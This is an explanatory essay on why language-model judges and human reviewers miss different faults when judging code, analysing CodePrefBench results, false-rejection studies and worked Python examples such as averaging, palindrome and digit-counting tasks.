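# Why language models and human reviewers miss different faults when they judge code

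## What it takes to judge whether a program is correct

Code review means reading a program that someone else wrote and deciding whether it does its job. Software teams use it to catch faults before a change reaches users, and until recently the reviewers were other programmers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now review code as well as write it. A *model judge* is a language model asked to judge code, either one program at a time or two side by side. An *annotator* is a person who judges code on request and records a label, usually for pay, for research or to create training data.

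Language models and human reviewers both make mistakes when judging code, and they seem to make different kinds. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had developers and models judge the same pairs of programs, so their judgments can be compared directly. One simple guess is that models miss edge cases while humans miss requirements.

Whether the slogan is true depends partly on what "requirement" and "edge case" mean. A *requirement* is something the task description says the program must do. An *edge case* is an unusual or extreme input, such as zero or an empty list, that a program may handle differently. Here are two Python attempts at the task "return the average of the positive numbers in a list".

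```
def program_a(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

def program_b(numbers):
    positives = [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
    return sum(positives) / len(positives)
```

Program A adds up all the numbers and divides by how many there are. For the list 4, 8 it returns 6, which is right. For 4, 8, −3 it returns 3, but the right answer is still 6 because only the positive numbers should count. Program B picks out the positive numbers before averaging, so it gets both lists right. But when given −1 and −2, it finds no positive numbers, divides zero by zero and crashes. Program A breaks a stated requirement, while Program B fails on an edge case that the description doesn't cover.

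A single fault can both break a requirement and involve an edge case. Suppose Program B had kept every number from zero upwards. For the list 0, 6 it would return 3 instead of 6. That breaks the requirement, since zero is not positive, but the fault shows up only in an edge case, when the list contains a zero. If a judge overlooked this fault, the miss could count as evidence for either half of the slogan, depending on who classified it.

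### Four steps

To reach a verdict on either program, a judge has to do four things:

1. read the requirements;
2. trace what the code does;
3. choose inputs to try;
4. turn the findings into a verdict.

The division is made for convenience, but it is close to what reviewers do. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced developers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers typically began by finding out what a change was for from its title, its description and any linked discussion. They then read the code, sometimes ran it, and ended by accepting the change, commenting or asking for more work. As they worked, they formed a picture of the solution they expected and compared the actual code with it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) similarly separates an orientation phase, in which the reviewer builds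 a story about what the change is meant to do and why, from an analytical phase that leads to a decision. Reviewers move back and forth between these activities, so the numbering shows which activities depend on which others, not necessarily the order in which they happen.

Nothing later makes up for misreading the requirements, even when they are only ten words long and look trivial to read. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a program that should multiply but adds instead. Its code may contain no memory fault or suspicious call, and a conventional scanner finds nothing wrong with it. Similarly, Program A correctly averages a list of numbers and is faulty only because the requirements include the word "positive". A judge can also read too much into a description. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*,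 list inferring non-existent constraints among the risks of having models assess code.

Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, define tracing more exactly as mentally simulating a program on concrete inputs to produce a concrete output, such as the value of f(1). They distinguish it from comprehension, which deals with abstract relationships, such as the value of f(x) for any x. A judge needs both, because a verdict of "correct" also covers inputs that nobody tried. For people, this strains working memory, the brain's short-term store. A cook can look at the counter to see which ingredients are left, but a reader has to remember the values of variables and the calls still waiting to finish, because they have no physical form. Even Program B requires the reader to keep two lists apart. If its last line divided by `len(numbers)`, the program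 would be wrong, but a tired reader could easily misread that line as the correct one.

The choice of inputs limits which faults a judge can find. Programs A and B give the same answer on the list 4, 8. Any list that contains both positive and non-positive numbers reveals the fault in Program A, but only a list with no positive numbers reveals the fault in Program B. To find that fault, a judge has to think of such a list, whether they run the code or trace it by eye.

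The judge must then reach a verdict, which takes more than reporting what they found. A judge who has seen Program B crash, for example, must still decide whether the crash counts against it.

A mistake at any of the four steps can lead to the same wrong verdict. Someone who accepts Program A may have skimmed past "positive", misread the code, tried only 4 and 8, or seen the output 3 and explained it away. Each mistake needs a different remedy. Trying more inputs helps a judge who tried too few, but does little for one who missed "positive", because that judge thinks 3 is the right average of 4, 8 and −3.

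### What silence in the description means

The ten-word task can be read in several ways, and whether Program B is correct depends on which reading is meant. If the program will only ever receive daily sales figures, at least one of which is above zero, the crash cannot happen and the program is correct. If the average of no numbers is treated as undefined, as in mathematics, the program should stop with an error, and Program B does, though its message is unhelpful. But if the result feeds a web page that has to show something every morning, the program should return zero or some marker for "no answer", so Program B is wrong.

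Convention can settle what a program should do when its description doesn't say. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) sorts the things a program might have to do into those the description specifies, those that convention or the existing code establishes, and those that remain open. The average of an empty list falls between convention and open choice, because common tools handle it differently. Python's statistics module raises an error when given no data, while NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, returns a "not a number" value with a warning.

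*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that it is unreasonable to hope that a true answer exists when nobody has written it down, because software engineering is partly a social process and engineers may disagree about the right behaviour. It suggests letting the author of a change decide. *TestJack* (2026) offers a more mechanical rule. It calls a requirement *ambiguous* if the description does not state it and most of the models that otherwise pass the task skip it, and it calls a description *underspecified* if it has at least one such requirement. Using the behaviour of capable models as evidence of what a description conveys is sensible up to a point, but the rule cannot distinguish ambiguity from a blind spot shared by all the models.

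It is more useful to ask how one would defend a verdict, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) recommends for every judgement that involves a model. Someone who rejects Program A can point to a word in the task. Rejecting Program B could be defended by citing a convention, a particular user's needs, or a personal sense of good practice, though personal preference gives the programmer little reason to accept the verdict.

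This affects how one counts mistakes. A *false acceptance* means judging a wrong program to be correct, and a *false rejection* means judging a correct program to be wrong. Accepting Program A is a false acceptance on any reading of the task. Rejecting Program B is a false rejection if the lists always contain a positive number, but a correct rejection if the web page is waiting. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous because authors disagree about which outcome is positive. Jin and Chen use "false negative" for a correct program that the judge rejected. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses it for a failed test that someone reports as passed, which is the opposite error.

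Neither error rate means much without the other. A judge who accepts everything never commits a false rejection.

### One program or two

So far the judge has looked at a single program and answered yes or no. In some set-ups the judge gives a score instead, commonly from one to five. In others, the judge sees two programs for the same task and picks the better one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls judging a single program point-wise judging and comparing two programs pair-wise judging.

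Choosing between two programs is a different task from approving one. A judge may rightly prefer Program B to Program A without having settled whether B is correct, and both may be broken. Comparison can also introduce its own errors. A judge who missed the word "positive" might test −1 and −2, see that Program A returns a plausible −1.5 while Program B crashes, and prefer A. The diligent search for edge cases would then have made the outcome worse, because the judge had misread the task.

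A wrong choice between two programs also provides less information than a wrong verdict on one. A judge who picks a faulty program over a correct one may have missed the fault or imagined one in the correct program, and the choice alone does not show which. A judge may also favour whichever program comes first or second, so Jiang and colleagues present every pair twice, with the correct program once in each position, and average the results.

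Some judges may also declare a *tie*, a judgement that neither program of a pair is better. A tie can arise indirectly, when a judge scores each program alone and gives both a four. *BigCodeArena*, a platform where people compare programs, lets voters answer "tie" or "both bad", but *BigCodeArena* (2025) treats the two answers alike when it ranks models. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish three kinds of tie. They studied judges of written answers, but the distinction also applies to code. A tie may be correct because the candidates are equivalent, it may be a reasonable response to a difference so slight that people disagree about it too, or it may hide a real difference that the judge missed. A tie is reasonable between Program B and a version of it that returns zero for an empty selection, if the description leaves that case open, but not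 between Programs A and B. Researchers can leave tied pairs out of the test material, as Liu and colleagues did, but a judge may still answer "tie" to a pair with a clear winner.

Beyond research, developers use choices between programs to train models that write code. Two programs for the same task, with a label marking which is better, form a *preference pair*. Developers train a *reward model* on many such pairs to score outputs, then use the scores to train the model that writes the code. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model of this kind for programs, which can also be used after training, when the finished model is in use. This saves asking a person about every output, but the reward model learns only to rank programs as the labels rank them, so the original judgements matter a great deal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such labels are not ground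 truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure, the questions may be ambiguous, and two reasonable annotators can disagree.

### Where the right answer comes from

To tell whether a judge erred, researchers compare its verdict with a *reference label*, the answer they treat as correct. They usually obtain this label by running tests. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. *CodeJudgeBench* labels a program good if it passes every test for its task and bad otherwise.

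Someone has to determine a test's expected output. Mughal and Bilal illustrate this with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "no" for 1900. To approve that answer, a reviewer has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance. So the person who writes the tests reads the description, picks some inputs and decides what the program should do in unclear cases. A test suite is in effect an earlier judgement of correctness, and it can go wrong at the same steps as any other judgement.

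A test suite may miss a fault. Program A passes if the tests use only lists of positive numbers, and its reference label is then "correct". While preparing the material for *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues found that an empty function passed all the tests for 9 of the 230 Java problems in a published collection. For 17 more, returning a fixed value such as zero was enough. They removed these problems because a judge who rightly rejected a worthless program would have been counted as making a false rejection. Omissions can also be subtler. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to build a cache, a store for quick retrieval of data. The tests exercised only the error handling, so a cache that stored nothing and found nothing passed.

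Tests can also require more than the task states. Aggarwal and Hu give an example from the web framework Django, where the task is to stop a date-selection widget from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The tests pass only if the widget returns the exact text "0-0-0". A programmer who fixes the crash by making the widget return the submitted values, as it already does for other invalid dates, fails the tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's distinction between *narrow* tests, which enforce one way of writing the solution, and *wide* tests, which check functions the description never asked for. In one task, a narrow test imports a helper function by a name that appears nowhere in the request. A test that requires the averaging program to return zero for the list −1, −2 would also be narrow. It would mark Program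 B wrong, and a judge who accepted B on a fair reading of the ten words would be recorded as making a false acceptance.

Weak tests are easier to expose than overdemanding ones, because a single wrong program that passes proves that a test is weak. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a program that fails proves nothing by itself, since it may be wrong or it may be correct and unfairly rejected, and someone has to check it against a loosely worded description to find out. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking whether the tests would pass every correct program written by competent developers who had read the description but seen neither the tests nor the original solution. Dan and colleagues call a task valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. As the averaging task is now worded, no test on the list −1, −2 can meet that standard. When Dan and colleagues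 found tests that enforced an unstated requirement, they usually added it to the instruction instead of changing the tests.

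## What developers and models got wrong on the same pairs of programs

Liu and colleagues took their tasks from HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP+ (378 tasks), two public collections of short Python exercises with large test suites that catch subtle faults. Each pair consisted of the published solution, written by a person, and a model-written program that had failed the tests. A limit of two pairs per task allowed up to 1,084 pairs, but some easy tasks had no wrong programs, and the final number was 660.

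These 660 pairs are the correctness part of the CodePrefBench benchmark. In another 352 pairs, the task is to pick the faster of two correct programs. In 207 it is to pick the more secure program, and in the last 145, the one developers would rather use. For that last part, the team started from 309 tasks and kept only the pairs on which three developers gave no conflicting answers, so a clear human preference is hard to find when tests can't show which program is better.

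Eighteen developers judged the pairs, with three assigned to each pair and the majority deciding. Two-thirds had a degree in computer science and 95% had more than two years of programming experience, though only 43% rated their own Python as advanced. The models received the task, the two programs and the criterion, with instructions to write brief feedback and then name the better program. Liu and colleagues removed all comments from the code, because comments can sway a model judge, and put the correct program first in about half the pairs.

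Developers and models judged the same programs under different conditions. Developers could call a tie, but the prompt pushed models to pick a winner. The human verdict combined three opinions, while the model's came from a single reply. Developers also noted that they could test programs by hand to check correctness, whereas the models could only read them.

### What the scores contain

The developers scored 84.9% on correctness. The best model, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, scored 68.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V2.5 each scored 65.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.2%. Four small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, scored between 48.5% and 52.4%, about the same as random guessing. Training on artificial preference pairs raised their scores to between 56.8% and 62.4%.

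These scores come from models that date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges have replaced them. *DevBench* (2026), for example, cites 74.66% for the later Gemini 2.5 Flash on CodeJudgeBench. That benchmark uses different pairs of programs, so comparing its score with these can't show how much models have improved.

The scores also hide a difference between the judges. An undecided answer earns half a point, which is what a random choice would earn on average:

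score = share right + ½ × share undecided

Liu and colleagues print half the undecided share beside each score. For the developers this is 9.4, so they were undecided on 2 × 9.4 = 18.8% of the pairs. Their score was 84.9, so they were right on 84.9 − 9.4 = 75.5% and chose the wrong program on the remaining 5.7%. The same steps give the figures in the other rows.

| Judge | Score | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
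|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, by majority | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.9% | 66.2% | 5.4% | 28.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 65.0% | 1.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 65.8% | 65.0% | 1.6% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.6% | 50.7% | 15.8% | 33.5% |

Out of 660 pairs, the developers picked the wrong program about 38 times and reached no decision about 124 times. Llama picked the wrong program about 187 times, about five times as often as the developers, though the headline gap between them is 16 points. When the developers reached a decision, they were right 93% of the time. Llama was right 70% of the time when it did.

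The developers fell 15.1 points short of a perfect score and lost most of those points, 9.4, on pairs they left undecided. Llama fell 31.1 points short and lost 28.4 of them by choosing the wrong program. *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?*, the 2025 version of the study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, puts the share of tasks that people left unsolved at 15% to 40%. The lower figure counts half of the undecided pairs as solved. If none of them count, the developers failed to identify the correct program in 24.5% of the correctness pairs.

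The models were not necessarily five times as prone to firm mistakes, because a developer who saw no difference could say so, while a model in the same position would usually name a winner anyway. Half of such guesses would be wrong. If Llama had known some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have needed to know only 37.8% of the answers to score 68.9%. No real judge simply either knows an answer or guesses at random, and the models gave reasons for their choices, but some of the 28.4% may well be guesses.

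The human score also comes from a panel of three developers. If each developer were right 75% of the time, made errors independently and had to choose a winner, their majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. If they tended to misjudge the same pairs, a single developer's score would be closer to the panel's. The study reports only the panel's score, so it doesn't show how well a single reviewer would have done.

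### Confidence, time and money

The developers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the difference between two programs. None of them reported low confidence on any part of the benchmark. On correctness, they gave 31.8% of their answers with very high confidence and the rest with high confidence. The share with very high confidence was 19.2% for security and 11.3% for efficiency. But they judged 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure, when each pair contained one program with a known weakness.

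Each developer took an average of 6.8 minutes to judge a correctness pair, so three judgements on each of the 660 pairs add up to about 224 hours. Efficiency and security pairs took about 9 minutes. Across the benchmark, the average was 7.8 minutes per developer, or 23.4 minutes for all three. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per task, using California's minimum wage. Experienced developers normally earn far more, so the real cost would be higher. Llama-3.1-405B cost about a hundredth of the $6.10 estimate, or some six cents per task.

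The developers led only on correctness. On efficiency they scored 74.9% against 81.2% for the best model, and on security 59.7% against 99.5%. A judge who answered "tie" to every security pair would have scored 50%. In one of these pairs, all three developers preferred a program that passes a command through the system's shell, where malicious text in the input could run as a separate command. The safer program treats the same text as plain text. A reviewer who doesn't know how the two Python functions behave can't make up for it by reading the task carefully or choosing better ordinary inputs.

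The wording of the request mattered in another security task, which originally asked for a "SHA1 hash", an outdated way of computing a digital fingerprint. DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the program that used SHA-1, which matched the request, but the reference label favoured the more secure alternative. Liu and colleagues reworded the instruction so that it no longer favoured either program.

### The shortest palindrome

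For the correctness pairs, Liu and colleagues print three cases with the models' replies and each developer's vote. In one, the task is to extend a word into the shortest possible palindrome, a text that reads the same in both directions. The task includes an example in which "cata" should become "catac".

Both programs look for an ending of the word that is already a palindrome, then add the letters before it in reverse. They differ in where they start looking:

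```
# correct program: longest ending first
for start in range(len(word)):

# wrong program: shortest ending first
for start in range(len(word) - 1, 0, -1):
```

Given "cata", the correct program checks the whole word, which isn't a palindrome, and then "ata", which is. Only the "c" comes before "ata", so the program adds a "c" to the end and returns "catac". The wrong program starts with the final "a". A single letter is always a palindrome, so it stops there, adds "cat" reversed to the end and returns "catatac". This is a palindrome, but it has seven letters instead of the five needed.

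All three developers chose the correct program, after 6, 7 and 20 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 both chose the wrong one. Claude understood that the shortest palindrome requires the longest suitable ending. A search from the beginning of the word finds that ending and a search from the end may not, but Claude claimed the reverse. DeepSeek claimed that the correct program might fail when the starting position is 0. That failure cannot occur, because the ending at position 0 is the whole word, and an earlier line already handles words that are palindromes.

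The wrong program fails on the example provided in the task, so exposing the fault didn't require an unusual input. Claude read the requirement correctly but made a mistake in tracing the code. DeepSeek misjudged an edge case because it ignored an earlier line. Liu and colleagues take the case as support for Gu and colleagues' (2024) finding that models accept plausible but wrong programs. The replies show just as clearly that the models found fault with a correct program.

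### The lower-case letters

In another task, the program has to split a text at its spaces, or at its commas if it has no spaces. If the text has neither, the program has to count the lower-case letters in it that are at odd positions in the alphabet. The position of "a" is 0, so the letters to count are "b", "d", "f" and so on.

This time all three developers chose the wrong program. They took 6 to 8 minutes, and two of them were very confident. Claude, DeepSeek and a small model that Liu and colleagues had trained all chose the correct one. Liu and colleagues say the models detected the words "lower-case letters", which the developers overlooked. On the project's website, the researchers suggest that the developers probably liked the wrong program for its simplicity.

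The models' replies, which the study prints in shortened form, both point to another fault: the wrong program uses ASCII values, the standard numbers by which computers store characters. The ASCII value of "a" is 97, which is odd, while its position in this task is 0, which is even, and odd and even are swapped in the same way for every lower-case letter. If the models described the program correctly, it counts "a" and "c" in "abc" and returns 2, when the answer should be 1. It also counts the wrong letters in "abcd" but returns the correct answer, 2, so a developer who tried only that input would not have seen an error.

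Claude wrote that the program counts "all characters", which may hint at the missing restriction to lower case, but neither excerpt states it outright. Liu and colleagues make the same mistake that the models pointed out when they summarise the task as counting "lower-case letters with odd ASCII values". *Critic-CoT* (2024) prints a critique that faults another answer to the same exercise for using ASCII values instead of alphabet positions, so the mistake seems easy to make.

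It is therefore unclear which detail the developers missed. The task stated it either way, so they did overlook a requirement, but the votes don't show at which step they went wrong.

### The number zero

The remaining task asks how many even and how many odd digits an integer has. For −12 the answer is one of each. In shortened form, the two programs are:

```
def by_text(n):
    even = sum(c in "02468" for c in str(n))
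    odd = sum(c in "13579" for c in str(n))
    return even, odd

def by_division(n):
    n, even, odd = abs(n), 0, 0
    while n > 0:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            even += 1
        else:
            odd += 1
        n //= 10
    return even, odd
```

The first function turns the number into text and looks at each character. The second looks at the last digit, removes it and continues as long as the number is greater than zero. They agree on every integer except 0, for which the text version correctly finds one even digit, while the division version never enters its loop and reports no digits.

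All three developers called the pair a tie, after 5, 6 and 7 minutes, and one was very confident. Claude and DeepSeek both preferred the division version, which is wrong, and neither mentioned zero in the excerpts. DeepSeek wrongly claimed that the text version mishandles negative numbers because it doesn't remove the minus sign first. The minus sign is in neither list of digits, so the program skips it and returns the task's example answer for −12. Claude conceded that ignoring the minus sign was correct, but called it potentially unexpected and judged the division version slightly more robust.

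The developers and the two models overlooked the same fault but received different scores. The developers got half a point for their tie, and the two models got nothing. The small trained model chose the correct program, but it outputs only a letter, so its answer doesn't show whether it detected the problem with zero.

In all three cases, Claude and DeepSeek chose the second program, which was correct in the task about letters and wrong in the other two. This could easily be chance, since Liu and colleagues picked the cases. The benchmark balances the order of the programs, so a judge gains nothing by always choosing the second one, but it could still do so. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) later traced much of model judges' error to the order of the programs. Presenting each pair in both orders, as CodeJudgeBench does, would show whether the reasons in the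 replies had anything to do with the choice.

### The original claim and the slogan

Liu and colleagues generalise from such cases that models tend to concentrate on "partial semantics or edge cases" and overlook related parts of the function, while people may miss important details "such as edge cases". This is nearly the opposite of the slogan that models miss edge cases while humans miss requirements.

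Its second half does have a basis. On their website, Liu and colleagues write in the heading for the task about letters that the human baseline "misses requirement details". A reader who saw only that heading could reasonably remember that the human weakness was missing requirements.

| Case | Fault in the wrong program | Developers | Claude and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindrome | Breaks the stated requirement "shortest", even on the given example | Right | Wrong, after false claims about the correct program |
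| Lower-case letters | Breaks a stated rule about which letters count | Wrong | Right |
| Zero | Fails on one edge case | Tie | Wrong, for reasons unrelated to zero |

The claim that humans miss requirements fits the task about letters, where the models did better. It doesn't fit the palindrome task, where the developers enforced the word "shortest" and the models missed a violation of it. It also doesn't explain the tie over zero, which would ordinarily be called an edge case. The claim that people overlook details covers both human failures, but it is so broad that few missed faults would contradict it.

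Both the models and the developers missed an edge case, zero, so that fault is not evidence of a difference between them. In the palindrome task, the models accepted a program that fails on an ordinary word. The original description fits the models' replies better, especially DeepSeek's, which twice raised an unusual situation that the correct program handles.

The two descriptions of models conflict less than they seem to. A judge can consider negative numbers and never think of zero. Naming an edge case is also easier than tracing the code through it, and DeepSeek named two but apparently traced neither to the end. In both tasks, the models understood what the program should do but had trouble tracing the code, and they made false statements about what it did.

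The human failures are harder to classify because the developers voted without explaining their choices. In the error over the letters, they firmly chose the wrong program, which happened on 5.7% of the pairs. In the error over zero, their vote was a tie, and they were undecided on more than three times as many pairs. The letters case, which best supports the slogan, is therefore the rarer kind of human failure. It is unknown how many of the other undecided pairs involved a disagreement over an edge case.

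### How much three cases can support

Liu and colleagues chose the cases because they were interesting and easy to understand, and they trimmed some of the programs and replies. They did not publish a count of errors by type. The developers were wrong or undecided on about 162 correctness pairs and Llama on about 223, so a few examples leave nearly all the failures undescribed. Liu and colleagues write that models "frequently" reason in this way, which is an impression formed by reading many replies. It deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how often models miss edge cases or people miss requirements.

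The choice of programs may also have favoured the developers. Every wrong program was a model's failed attempt, so the benchmark leans towards tasks that are hard for models and mistakes they are likely to accept. A model judge may also favour code that resembles its own. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had models review drafts by a small model. A larger model left 17.9% of the drafts unchanged, while the small model left 27.2% unchanged. The small model may have favoured its own code, or it may have been worse at finding faults. Separating the two explanations would require wrong programs written by people as well as by models.

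The models may have had the advantage of seeing some of the correct programs in training. These programs are published solutions, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that a widely used collection of training code contains close matches to many of them. If the models did see them, their low scores are more striking, because recognising the published solution would have been enough to identify the correct program.

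The comparison is also uneven because the developers could run the programs and the models could not. Trying "cata" on both palindrome programs gives the answer within a minute, so the developers' correct votes may owe more to running the code than to better reasoning. How many of them ran it is unknown. They evidently didn't try zero on the digit counters, since the two programs give different answers for it. A fairer comparison would either let the models run the programs too or limit the developers to reading.

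The programs are also all short and self-contained. Liu and colleagues write that models struggle with "the big picture", but in the palindrome task the big picture is a function of a few lines. They acknowledge as a limitation that real software changes depend on other files and on libraries. A requirement that a developer overlooks in a three-sentence exercise might be easier to miss in a long specification, or easier to catch if a colleague has just been discussing it.

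Finally, the models had to give brief feedback before choosing, which left them little room to trace a program step by step. The pairs also don't show whether a model would have rejected the correct program if it had seen that program alone, though DeepSeek's objections to the palindrome program and the digit counter suggest that it might have. Jin and Chen tested this by giving models correct programs one at a time, and the models often judged them faulty.

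## How models reject correct code: imagined faults and added requirements

Program B, from the averaging task, crashed on a list with no positive numbers. Suppose the task now reads "return the average of the positive numbers in a list, or zero if there are none", and the programmer adds two lines to cover that case:

```
def program_c(numbers):
    positives = [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
    if not positives:
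        return 0
    return sum(positives) / len(positives)
```

Program C is correct, but a model judge may still reject it. The judge flags the division in the last line, a sensible place to look for faults, as a division by zero when the list is −1, −2. Tracing that list through the function would show that `positives` is empty, so the condition `not positives` holds and the function returns 0 before reaching the division. The judge answers "no" without this trace. DeepSeek's objection to the correct palindrome program arose in the same way.

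Most of this review is good. The judge read the task correctly and chose the input that breaks Program B, but it didn't trace the code on that input and so reported an imagined fault.

A judge can also reject Program C by adding a requirement, for example that the function should handle words in the list. The program does fail on words, since Python stops with an error when it compares a word with zero, but the task doesn't mention them. Running the program on −1, −2 shows that the imagined fault doesn't exist, whereas running it on a list of words only confirms the judge's objection. The judge has to reread the task to see that the objection doesn't matter.

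In one reply that Jin and Chen print, the model was right to reject the program but clearly had not traced it for every input. The function should count the digits of a number by removing the last digit until the number is 0, but its loop stops at 12 instead. The model identified this fault and correctly worked out that 12345 shrinks to 12, where the loop ends too early. It then wrongly gave the same result for 11223305 and 4123459, which shrink to 0 without ever becoming 12, so the program runs forever. Jin and Chen describe the reply as identifying the symptom correctly, but it does so for only one of the three inputs.

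### Correct and buggy versions of the same program

Jin and Chen took more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small collection of algorithms with known faults). Every task had a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged each program on its own, without running it.

With the shortest of the three prompts, the model only had to answer whether the code met the requirement. With the second, it also had to explain its answer briefly. With the longest, it gave its verdict and then, if the verdict was "no", explained the problem in detail and wrote a corrected program.

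| Model and prompt | HumanEval: false rejection | HumanEval: false acceptance | MBPP: false rejection | MBPP: false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 74.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% | 87.9% | near 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% | 58.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% | 55.7% | 6.9% |
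| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | 5.4% |

On HumanEval, both models started by wrongly rejecting about a quarter of the correct programs. The longest prompt raised GPT-4o's rate to almost three quarters and Claude's by ten percentage points. On MBPP, Claude wrongly rejected more than half of the correct programs with every prompt. On QuixBugs, false rejections rose from 35% to 60% for GPT-4o and from 40% to 50% for Claude.

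With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 MBPP programs and wrongly rejected 184. With the longest, it wrongly accepted almost none but wrongly rejected 451, or about 14 more false rejections for each false acceptance it avoided. Its rejections also became much weaker evidence of a bug. Half of the programs were buggy to begin with. A program that GPT-4o rejected had a 73% chance of being buggy with the shortest prompt, but only a 53% chance with the longest.

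The other models mostly moved in the same direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less than GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B rejected most correct programs under every prompt. Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval when asked for an explanation. Its false rejections fell from 35.9% to 31.1%, and its false acceptances rose from 6.7% to 14.6%.

Training can produce a similar trade-off. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge programs from programming contests and tried penalizing it for false acceptances. On the harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

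Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, consider false rejections less harmful than false acceptances, because merging faulty code causes bugs while a false rejection mainly inconveniences the author. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) argues the opposite, because developers learn to ignore a check that keeps rejecting good code. At 14 false rejections for each false acceptance avoided, the second argument seems stronger, unless a missed bug would do serious damage.

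### Why the prompt changes the verdict

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o writes "no" before it writes the explanation or the fix, so neither can have led it to that answer. The instructions may have, because only a "no" gives the model a problem to explain and a program to repair in the remaining two steps. But this can't account for the whole effect. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval rose by 47 points, and 32 of those came with the second prompt, which required an explanation for either verdict.

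An explanation written after the verdict may also give reasons that didn't lead to it. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether the models' explanations supported their verdicts. GPT-4o found 61 contradictions in its own replies, and in 93% of them it had rejected a program that its explanation described as fine. In most of Gemini's contradictions, it instead accepted a program while pointing out defects in it.

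Asking a model for more analysis doesn't necessarily increase false rejections. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested two prompts that don't ask for a fix and put the analysis before the verdict. In one, the model lists the task's requirements and checks the code against each. In the other, it describes what the program should do and what the code does, then compares the two. With the comparison prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4% with a plain yes-or-no question and 11.0% when it had to explain and fix. On MBPP, however, listing the requirements reduced GPT-4o's score from 63.7% to 48.3%, perhaps because a model that writes such a list can add requirements of its own. The study also used only correct programs, so a judge could have improved its score just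 by becoming more lenient.

Models also reject correct code when they analyze it before giving a verdict. Cihan and colleagues had models consider edge cases and give feedback before classifying a program, then suggest a correction if they found it faulty. GPT-4o accepted only 42% of HumanEval's correct solutions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 67%. Asking a model to analyze code by looking for faults apparently has much the same effect as asking it to repair them.

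The direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact rates. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's earlier study and 26.2% in the later one, though both used a plain yes-or-no question.

### The reasons that models give

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections into twelve categories by main reason. Four categories cover 87% of the explanations. The examples in this table are invented to show what each complaint might look like for Program C.

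| Reason | Number | Share | Invented example for Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported logic error | 2,018 | 48.2% | "The way it calculates the average is wrong" |
| Added requirement | 589 | 14.1% | "It should ignore words in the list" |
| Boundary error | 553 | 13.2% | "The comparison should be `>=`" |
| Misread specification | 492 | 11.7% | "It should average all the numbers" |
| Eight other reasons | 538 | 12.8% | "It may divide by zero" |

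Complaints about style, speed and rounding were rare. The models were mostly claiming that the programs didn't work.

These figures only partly support the idea that models fixate on edge cases. Boundary errors make up 13% of the reasons. Even if all eight smaller categories concerned unusual inputs, which they don't, the total would be 26%. The most common complaint is that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, and models often make it without giving an input on which the code would fail. The figures may undercount edge cases, because each explanation is counted only once, under its main reason, and some complaints may have started with an edge case that the explanation never mentions. Models often raise edge cases, but they more often object to something less definite. In both cases they haven't checked the objection against the code.

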